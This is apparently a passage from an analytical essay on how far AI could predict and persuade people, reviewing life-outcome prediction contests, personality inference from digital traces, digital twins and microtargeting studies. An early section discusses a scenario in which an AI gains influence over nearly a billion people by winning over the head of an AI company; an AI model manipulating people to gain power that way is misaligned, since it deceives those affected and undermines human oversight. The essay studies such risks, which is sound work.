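In a 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo gave an early version of the small-edge view. He considered persuasion tools such as news feeds, chatbots and a "coach" that tells a human persuader what to say next, and thought it would be a big deal if they made ideas spread 10% better or requests succeed 30% more often. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse.

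Such small numbers matter partly because their effects compound. If each person who hears an idea passes it on to one other person on average, the number of new hearers each round stays constant. If they pass it on to 1.1 people, that number is nearly seven times as large after 20 rounds and 117 times after 50. In practice the growth would stop earlier, because the idea would run out of new people to reach or meet a rival that had also improved.

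Close contests are another reason a small edge can be enough. In 2000 the US presidency came down to 537 votes in Florida, out of nearly six million. Nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, so a realistic calculation has to include uncertainty. Suppose a race looks even, and the final margin has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A campaign that can add one point to its margin raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. It could still easily lose, but a party with the same advantage in 100 such races would win about 60 of them, which could be enough to control a legislature.

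In this kind of contest, exposure can matter more than skill, since a campaign gains more by reaching ten times as many voters than by doubling its effect on each one. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026) accepts that AI is very persuasive but warns that turning this into real-world influence may be harder.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, also finds that AI's success in experiments has mostly not carried over to the outside world. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other white-collar work, and much more slowly than software engineering. People who believe in low ceilings can take this as a sign that the experiments exaggerate AI's ability. People who worry about a small edge can reply that the public has not yet had enough exposure to AI, in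 which case its influence should grow as more people talk to chatbots every day. Linch belongs to the second group, and expects AI to surpass the best human politicians and diplomats without any trick that hijacks the mind.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could quickly gain access to nearly one billion people by winning over the head of a major AI company whose chatbots they use. A friend of the author objected that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice a new way of gaining influence and push back. The author replies that this market has failed before, since revolutions are common and some dictators have ruled until they died. These examples show that society's resistance sometimes fails, especially in a crisis, but not that anyone can make it fail when they choose.

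A small edge is worth much less if everyone has it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that being better than your opponent always helps in a competition, but if everyone improves, nobody ends up ahead. She imagines a world where much better advertisements soon meet "much better immune responses", although she guesses that AI has a lot of room to surpass humans in general. Kokotajlo gives two reasons why the advantages might not cancel out: the largest movements and the platform owners will have the most money and data, and groups will use the tools on their own members. If two rival parties both make their supporters harder to win over, neither gains votes, but both become more dogmatic and find it harder to agree on anything.

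### Where the three positions disagree

Few people who hold these positions have discussed all nine disputed points below, so some entries give what a position implies rather than what its holders have written.

| Disputed point | People can be steered almost at will | Ceilings are low | A small edge is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or missing data in individual lives | Mostly missing data, which a better observer could collect or infer | Largely chance, plus facts that nobody can know in time | Doesn't matter much, because group averages show whom to approach |
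| What digital traces reveal | Enough to simulate a particular person | Habits and broad traits, but little about a person's next big decision | Enough to choose a slightly better message |
| Collective dynamics | A superior mind could foresee cascades and start them through the right people | Early accidents decide what spreads, so nobody can plan a hit reliably | Single cases are unpredictable, but ideas that spread slightly better win more often |
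| Forecast horizon | Lengthens considerably with intelligence | Little longer than the best human teams can manage | Need not lengthen, because a persuader can react to events |
| Laws of history | Regularities exist, and a superior mind could exploit them | No law is precise enough to predict particular events | Unnecessary, because crises recur and an AI can wait for one |
| Reflexivity | A means of control, since a chosen forecast can bring about the result | A further limit, since people react to forecasts and upset them | A modest help, for example in making a candidate look like a winner |
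| Size of influence | Large for most people, once the persuader finds the right approach | Small, especially against people's own interests | Small per person, but large in total with wide exposure |
| Coercion | Useful but seldom necessary | Produces obedience while it lasts, but rarely conviction | Unnecessary, because willing helpers are easy to find |
| Resistance | Weak, because people will have good reason to trust an AI that is usually right, as *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues | Strong, and it adapts to new methods | Real, but slower or less evenly spread than the tools |

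## Are individual lives unpredictable for want of data or because of chance?

The most thorough tests of how well people can predict individual lives have been contests where many teams forecast the same outcomes from the same data. The best known is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had spoken to the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict those outcomes for the other half. These were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's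 material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken job training.

None of the 160 teams predicted accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with only four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many teams. It used the mother's race, her education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome or a similar measure at age 9. The teams used many different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the truth. They also failed on the same families, mostly those with unusual results, such as very high or very low grades.

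This makes it unlikely that a somewhat better algorithm would have predicted much more accurately from the same data, but it doesn't show whether the errors came from missing data or chance. Suppose one family loses its home after a car accident, and another because of a debt that no interviewer asked about. Every team would miss both. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy.

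The six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, only 0.01 better than a model with a single variable. The exceptions were mostly outcomes that change slowly or predictably. R² was 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The child's sex and height at age 9 were enough to match the result for height.

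Scales that combine several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random noise in single answers tends to cancel out in a combined score. Some of the apparent unpredictability of lives therefore comes from noise in how researchers measure them.

### What the best forecasts missed

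Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had gone wrong. They focused on children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. The lead interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the grades, which reduced the risk of steering a family towards a convenient explanation.

Some of the causes arose after age 9, when the data ended. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. The model predicted that Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

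Other causes were already present by age 9, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Her average was 3.75 rather than the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of four possible answers. That answer didn't show that they fought physically, or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

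Better questions might have improved the forecasts for Lola and Hennessey, but the researchers did not find a short list of missing questions that would have helped much across all the families. Different things mattered in each case. For one boy, it was a landlord who built a gym in the basement. Forecasting from a survey that asked about every such possibility would require data on far more families.

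The interviews are better at finding possible causes than at measuring their effects. Many children lose a parent without failing at school, so even someone who knew about the death could not have predicted with certainty what would happen to Bella. An explanation that sounds complete afterwards might have justified only a modest change to the forecast.

### Whether national records do better

A few thousand families may be too few to learn accurate predictions from. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish government records, which cover the country's whole population. The researchers turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of events, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. The model is a transformer, the type of neural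 network behind modern language models. After it had learned general patterns from over two million people, the researchers tested whether it could predict which adults aged 55 or under would die in the next four years.

Its accuracy was 78.8% on a scale that gives deaths and survivals equal weight, so this is not the share of Danes it classified correctly. The researchers weighted the score because more than 95% of people in this age group survived, so predicting survival for everybody would be right more than 95% of the time. With equal weights, that strategy scores 50%, and a model that used only age and sex scored 55.5%.

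The records contain a good deal of information about who will die. Unlike in the Fragile Families Challenge, extracting it took a flexible method. A standard logistic regression that counted the events in each person's records scored 63.9%, while a neural network with the same counts scored 76.8%. The records cover enough people for a complicated model to learn from. An older type of network scored 77.8% with the same sequences as the transformer, so the transformer itself contributed little.

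For an individual, the prediction is still weak. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, told Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that she would not quit her job and head for the Bahamas because of it. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had placed them at or near the lowest predicted risk of death. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Employment and hospital records could hardly have revealed the accidents in advance, but a scan or screening test might have detected the cancers.

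Other attempts to predict death have been less successful. Breen and Seltzer could explain almost none of the variation in men's lifespans with census data, and the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026) reported a study in which machine learning predicted individual deaths no better than classical methods. These results are compatible with life2vec's, because predicting death within four years from hospital records is much easier than predicting a whole lifespan from a census form.

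The best recent evidence that new methods can still greatly improve some predictions comes from *LifeSentence* (2026), which trained a language model on surveys that follow the same people for years. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, about three times as often as the next-best deep-learning model. When the next event was death, it was right 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the next-best method. But overall the model was wrong about two times in three, even though many of the events, such as finishing school, happen at about the same age for most people. Every model in the comparison did worse for people in their twenties, when a lot happens in a short time.

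### Predicting births in the Netherlands

None of these studies measured how much of the error was due to chance. A Dutch contest came closer, because biologists know a good deal about the role of chance in having a child. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 and earlier. Some teams learned from official registers covering the income, education, housing, relatives and colleagues of about four million people. A larger group used a detailed survey, but knew the outcomes of only 987 people.

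The contest scored models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 1 for a perfect model. It does not count correct predictions that someone will not have a child, which are easy to make. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, so its F1 was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / 1.19, or 0.59. Of every 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model identified 96 of them, missed 54, and wrongly predicted a child for about 79 other people. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. R² was 0.35 for the register model and 0.53 for the survey model, far above the values for the six outcomes in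 the Fragile Families Challenge. By comparison, life2vec's F1 for deaths was 0.44, although F1 tends to be lower for rarer events.

The same effect inflates the survey's lead over the registers, because 22% of the people in the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. When the researchers corrected for this, the best survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, which is still no worse than that of the register model, which was trained on data from more than 2,000 times as many people.

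Unlike the official records, the survey asked people whether they expected to have a child, and when. A model that used only these answers reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the researchers removed the answers from the winning model, its F1 dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. People evidently know things about their own future that 25 years of official records do not show.

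More advanced methods did not help. Both winning models combined large numbers of decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions. On the register data, a transformer and a language model each scored 0.57. The language model's designers attribute most of its score to a decision-tree model's prediction, which they had included in the text it was given about each person. But it was a small model from 2024 that could process only about three pages per person, and the teams' secure computers were slow to use. A much larger model with the full records might do better.

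There is stronger evidence that the teams had got most of what they could from their data. The register model barely improved after its first 100,000 cases. Combining the teams' models did not raise the best score, and all five top register models missed the same 21% of new parents. New information did help. Adding the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, partly because the registers contained facts that the survey lacked.

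### How much chance there is in having a child

Sivak and colleagues then estimated the best score that anyone could achieve if the only obstacle were chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They did this by simulating a population in which they knew exactly what caused each birth:

1. They took the age, partnership status and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey, and created an artificial population by repeatedly picking from these women at random.
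2. They gave each artificial woman a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age, and a random age at which she becomes sterile. Both came from distributions that earlier studies had measured.
3. Each woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. Chance determined when she succeeded and whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth.
4. Women without partners had no children. Women who had a partner but did not want a child had none either, except for a number of births from contraceptive failure that the researchers assigned at random.
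5. They trained a simple model on part of this population, using only age, partnership status and intentions, and calculated its F1 on the rest.

In the simulation, only those three facts and chance affect who has a child. The model is given all three facts, so its remaining errors come from chance, and its F1 is the highest any model could achieve.

Chance in conception alone lowers the ceiling very little, because three years is a long time. To give birth before the end of the period, a woman has to conceive within about 27 months. If her chance of conceiving is 20% a month, she will almost certainly do so, and even at 5% a month she has a 75% chance (1 − 0.95^27), ignoring miscarriages.

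Contraceptive failure matters more. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, and if all of them were random, no model could predict more than 83% of births. But some unplanned births happen because people use contraception incorrectly or not at all. This is more common in some groups than in others, so these births are partly predictable. The researchers therefore also calculated a ceiling that assumes only 1% of births result from random contraceptive failure.

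| | Survey precision | Survey recall | Survey F1 | Register F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the contest | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ceiling if 17% of births are contraceptive failures | 91% | 83% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Ceiling if 1% of births are contraceptive failures | 91% | 98% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

This kind of chance explains between about a tenth and three tenths of the gap between the best model and a perfect score for the registers, and between a quarter and just over half for the survey. To reach the survey ceiling, a model would have to raise recall from 66% to at least 83% without losing precision. The survey teams raised recall by eight percentage points over the whole contest.

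The survey figures are less certain, because the researchers tested those models on only 395 people. The 95% confidence interval for the best model runs from 0.68 to 0.83, and the interval for the lower ceiling runs from 0.81 to 0.92. These intervals overlap, so the best survey model could already be close to its ceiling if nearly all unplanned births are random. The gap for the registers is much too large to explain this way.

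Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance rather than missing data, because the simulation leaves out most of the ways chance affects families. Its couples start trying for a child immediately, never change their minds and never separate, whereas real people lose jobs, fall ill and meet new partners. In the survey, people who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within a year or two. Some of the first group may have changed their minds or not found a partner. Sivak and colleagues therefore think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate.

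### Whether any of the error is irreducible

Yan and Rahal hold that any limit on prediction depends on the information used, so a failed forecast never shows that an outcome is unpredictable in itself. Besides true randomness, they list three sources of error that progress could remove: an imperfect model, poor measurement of the facts used to predict, and poor measurement of the outcome. They point out that some kinds of biological data have only recently become practical to collect, and suggest that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". They also worry that people who believe life trajectories can't be predicted will give up on policies that could use better forecasts to prevent harm.

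The Dutch results support much of this. Someone with only the register data might have thought births less predictable than they are. The objection also applies to the simulated ceiling, because a fertility test could reveal some of the differences between women that the simulation treats as random. Sivak and colleagues accept this, but they think that improving predictions much further would require data on individual menstrual cycles and events inside cells, which will probably never be available. Their ceiling is best understood as relative to the information a forecaster could realistically have.

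But the objection does not show that better data would make lives easy to predict. Yan and Rahal themselves accept that some outcomes may be truly random and that some data may be impossible to collect. If nobody can know how close current forecasts are to the final ceiling, we can't be sure that they could improve much.

No record made when Bella was 9 could include her father's later death, although his medical history might have shown that he was at risk. To do better, a forecaster would also have to predict the lives of her father and everyone else who might affect her, and each of those predictions would have its own errors. The forecaster could revise the prediction about Bella after her father's death, but that would be a different and easier prediction, over a shorter period.

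A more capable intelligence would therefore gain the most where the missing facts already exist and could be collected, as with a couple's plans or an undetected tumour. To improve predictions using only the Dutch registers, it would have to find patterns that every team had missed. For events several years away, it would also have to foresee later accidents, illnesses and changes of mind.

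## How much digital traces and personal data reveal about a person

Websites and phones record far more about people than any survey does. A famous study of what such records reveal used Facebook Likes, which people give to pages, songs and products they want to endorse. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) condensed the Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers into 100 numbers per person, then used simple statistical models to predict each volunteer's characteristics from those numbers. The reported accuracy was 95% for telling African Americans from white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak hints such as a Like for Britney Spears.

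*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality judgements made by a computer from people's Facebook Likes with those made by their friends. It used the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation with people's own questionnaire scores was 0.56 for the computer's judgements and 0.49 for the friends', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse.

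### What the accuracy figures mean for one person

The 88% for gay and straight men is an AUC, which means that if one gay man and one straight man were picked at random, the model would score the gay man higher 88% of the time. In practice, the model would have to classify men without being given such pairs. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, so 10,000 of them would include 430 gay men and 9,570 straight men. Suppose that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, and that the threshold is set to catch half of the gay men. The model would then flag 215 gay men and about 460 straight men, so it would be wrong about two thirds of the people it flagged. Gay men would be seven times as common on that list as in the sample, which might make it useful to an advertiser, but it would be a very poor basis for accusations against individuals.

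Correlations also make predictions sound more accurate than they are. With r = 0.56, R² is 0.31, and the computer's typical error is only 17% smaller than if it had guessed the average for everyone. If scores follow a bell curve, the computer places a person on the correct side of the average 69% of the time, compared with 66% for a friend. The friends filled in only a 10-item form, which may have made their ratings less accurate.

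Later research has been less favourable to computers. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) combined 42 studies of computer prediction and found an average correlation of 0.30, enough to correctly place someone above or below average on a trait 60% of the time. In 30 other samples, human judges' correlations ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. These results don't establish whether computers or humans are better, because they judged different people from different information, but the lower average for computers suggests that the earlier 0.56 was unusually high. Digital traces reveal some outward facts about as well as they reveal personality. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income.

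Language models can judge personality without special training, but their results vary a lot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 achieved correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 from Facebook posts, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026). When GPT-4 interviewed people instead, the best correlation was 0.44, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional experiences and found no correlation above 0.27. They used models that were weak by 2026 standards and a questionnaire with only two questions per trait.

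The most favourable study is *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026). Models rated people's personalities from their streams of thought and video diaries, and these ratings matched the people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by other people usually do. But in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a questionnaire as a particular Facebook user would, and found that including the user's posts didn't consistently improve the answers. People may reveal more when they think aloud than when they post for an audience. If so, improving the models alone would do little to improve predictions from posts.

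### The reliability ceiling

Even someone who understood a person perfectly could not predict their test score perfectly, because people misread questions, guess, and answer differently in different moods. Psychologists treat a score as the sum of a stable true value and random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values, and they can estimate it by giving the same people the test twice and correlating the results. A predictor who knew everyone's true value would reach

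maximum r = √reliability

In the Facebook study, openness scores from two sittings of the test had a correlation of only 0.50. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.43 with the test scores, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test itself. This is a reasonable comparison between two imperfect measures, but a good predictor could exceed 0.50 because it need not contain the random error that a second test does. The highest correlation a predictor could be expected to reach with the test scores was √0.50, or about 0.71. Dividing 0.43 by 0.71 gives an estimated correlation of 0.61 with people's true openness, so Likes accounted for about 37% of the variation in it.

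This ceiling depends on the test as well as the person. The Facebook study used a 20-item questionnaire, with four questions per trait. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, five times as many questions would raise the reliability from 0.50 to 0.83 and the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.91. Youyou and colleagues used a 100-item questionnaire, which may explain part of their higher correlation. The formula assumes that the inconsistency in people's answers is noise that averages out. If people really changed between the two sittings, more questions would not help as much, but a predictor with more recent information about them could exceed the ceiling.

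### Two verdicts on digital twins

A digital twin is an AI model given data about one real person so that it can answer new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answered them again two weeks later. The study's twins matched participants' answers 85% as often as participants repeated their own, according to Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*.

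A 2026 revision of the study used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and twins with both interview and survey data matched those answers 72.8% of the time, or 92% as often. A smaller model that also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. These ratios make the twins look better than they are, because someone who gave the most common answer to every question would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of people's own consistency. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

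Here too, a predictor can be right more often than people are consistent with themselves. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each person gives their usual answer 88% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer on about 79% of questions (0.88² + 0.12²), but a predictor that always names the usual answer will be right 88% of the time. The real survey has questions with more than two answers, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the twins had more room to improve than the comparison with 79.5% implies.

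Peng and colleagues were much more pessimistic. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new experiments with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

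| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All their earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Predictions based on over 500 answers were only 0.002 more accurate than those based on demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more, to 0.20, but a correlation of that size places someone on the correct side of the average only about 56% of the time.

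Park and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated one for each question across many people. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 7, 4 and 2, and Ben answers them with 6, 5 and 1. A model with no information about either of them could predict the average answers, 6.5, 4.5 and 1.5, for both. Its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each person's answers, because they reflect which statements people tend to agree with. But they wouldn't show whether Ann or Ben agrees more with any statement. This probably explains why twins with only demographic data reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality in Park's study, even though their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the average for everybody.

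But this difference in method does not explain everything. A predictor that ignores differences between people cannot beat 59.3% on the General Social Survey, and Park's best twins beat that figure by 13 to 16 points, so their predictions reflected some individual differences. They also had an easier task than the twins in the Columbia experiments, which asked people to react to new situations. Park's interviews about people's lives and opinions were good preparation for predicting their other opinions. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. When Park's participants played games for real money, the extra data did not help, and no prompted twin predicted their choices better than the sample average did, although people were fairly consistent from one occasion to the next.

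The choice of model seems to matter less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.23, came from the older GPT-4.1. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used answers from the same group of people to test several models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, while correlations within a person were medium to large. The twins' answers were also too accurate. On a question about African countries that most people have to guess at, one model gave the correct number 99.95% of the time, no matter whom it was imitating.

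Some of these failures look fixable. People were consistent in the money games, which indicates a pattern in their choices that the twins did not capture. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, and cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted people's later behaviour from their everyday computer use. For now, twins are much better at reproducing what someone would say about a familiar subject than at predicting what they would do in an unfamiliar situation.

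### Whether knowing a person buys influence

Knowing someone's personality helps a persuader only if people with different personalities respond differently to the same message. Suppose one slogan moves extraverts by 6 points and introverts by 4, and another does the reverse. Either slogan would move an evenly mixed audience by 5 points, while a campaign that knew everyone's type could match slogans to people and move them by 6. Kosinski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between extraversion predicted from Facebook Likes and measured extraversion. At that accuracy, a campaign would classify about 63% of people correctly and move the audience by about 5.3 points, losing most of the possible gain.

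The best-known field evidence for targeting people by personality comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), a study of advertisements that reached about 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers chose audiences who had liked pages typical of, for example, extraverts or introverts. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality received up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

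The 50% increase in purchases started from a very low rate. The beauty retailer's campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched audiences were the same size, matching raised purchases from about 10 to 15 per 100,000 people. That increase could be worth a lot to a shop, but nearly everyone in both audiences bought nothing.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its software shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so the audiences may have differed in ways unrelated to personality. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection is serious because the results could look the same if the software had shown the matched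 advertisements to people who were more likely to buy anyway.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made psychological targeting notorious. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz that far fewer people had taken. It worked for Ted Cruz's and Donald Trump's presidential campaigns, and its executives boasted of profiling American voters individually. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used common techniques, and that some staff had privately worried that its marketing didn't match its work. Nobody ran a controlled test of its advertisements, so no one knows how many votes they changed. The scandal is strong evidence that a company could take personal data on a huge scale, but it barely supports the claim that the data gave the company unusual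 power over voters.

Controlled experiments have since tested political targeting directly. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested many messages beforehand and used machine learning to choose the best one for each kind of person. In their first study, this targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternative strategies, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies. They also found no extra benefit from using more than one fact about each person. A campaign might therefore get most of the available gain from knowing only someone's party or age.

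Evidence is mixed on whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader's demographics and politics worked no better overall than generic ones. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit in live debates among 900 people. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81% higher than a human debater's, with a wide confidence interval of 26% to 161%. Without that information, it had no clear advantage over humans. In far larger experiments on conversational AI by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalisation added less than one percentage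 point on average, so the small debate study probably overstates how much such information usually helps.

These gains may be modest partly because a profile describes how someone usually is, while persuasion depends partly on how they feel at the time. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological scales. They attributed 74% of the variation to differences between posts by the same person and 26% to differences between people. The 74% includes measurement error, which could be large because their two scoring methods hardly agreed on individual scales. They also found that language models gave nearly the same reply to a panicking user as to a confident one, so the models made little use of the information they already had.

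A persuader could instead use a digital twin to test messages in advance. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments on their twins and found that even the best-informed twins exaggerated the effects about fivefold. The twins got the relative sizes of the five effects almost right, with a correlation of 0.92. If this held for persuasive messages, a twin could help to choose the strongest message but would badly overestimate its effect. Five experiments are too few to be confident that it would hold, and an average effect does not show which message would work on a particular person.

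Knowing what people need may be worth more than knowing their personalities. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant, and sent them offers at the right time. These customers would soon be buying baby clothes somewhere, so the retailer did not need to know whether they were extraverts or persuade them to want anything new.

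## Why hits and cascades are hard to predict even with full information

A forecaster who knew every listener's taste would still struggle to name next year's hit song, because listeners' choices also depend on what other people are playing. Social scientists call it cumulative advantage when something becomes more popular because it is already popular. A small early accident can then make a large difference to the outcome.

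### An urn and a riot

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after n draws, every possible number of red draws from 0 to n has a probability of 1/(n + 1). In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

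Before the first draw, even someone who knows everything about the urn can do no better than guess a final share of one half, a forecast with an R² of 0. Red had no advantage at the start even in an urn that ends up 90% red, though the result may make it look as if it did.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), described a different source of surprise. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose a crowd of 100 contains one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window but nobody joins in, even though the average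 threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Nothing in Granovetter's crowd is random, so anyone who knew every threshold could predict the outcome perfectly. But a slightly wrong survey of those thresholds could miss the difference between a riot and one person breaking a window, which is one reason revolutions can surprise everyone. Some crowds are less fragile. If 1,000 people included ten with each threshold from 0 to 99, changing any one person's threshold would not stop the riot.

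### Eight versions of the same market

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have succeeded by luck. Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that to settle this, we would have to rerun history several times and see how often the book succeeded.

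Researchers ran the same small music market, called Music Lab, eight times in parallel, which nobody can do for Harry Potter. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who choose independently. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

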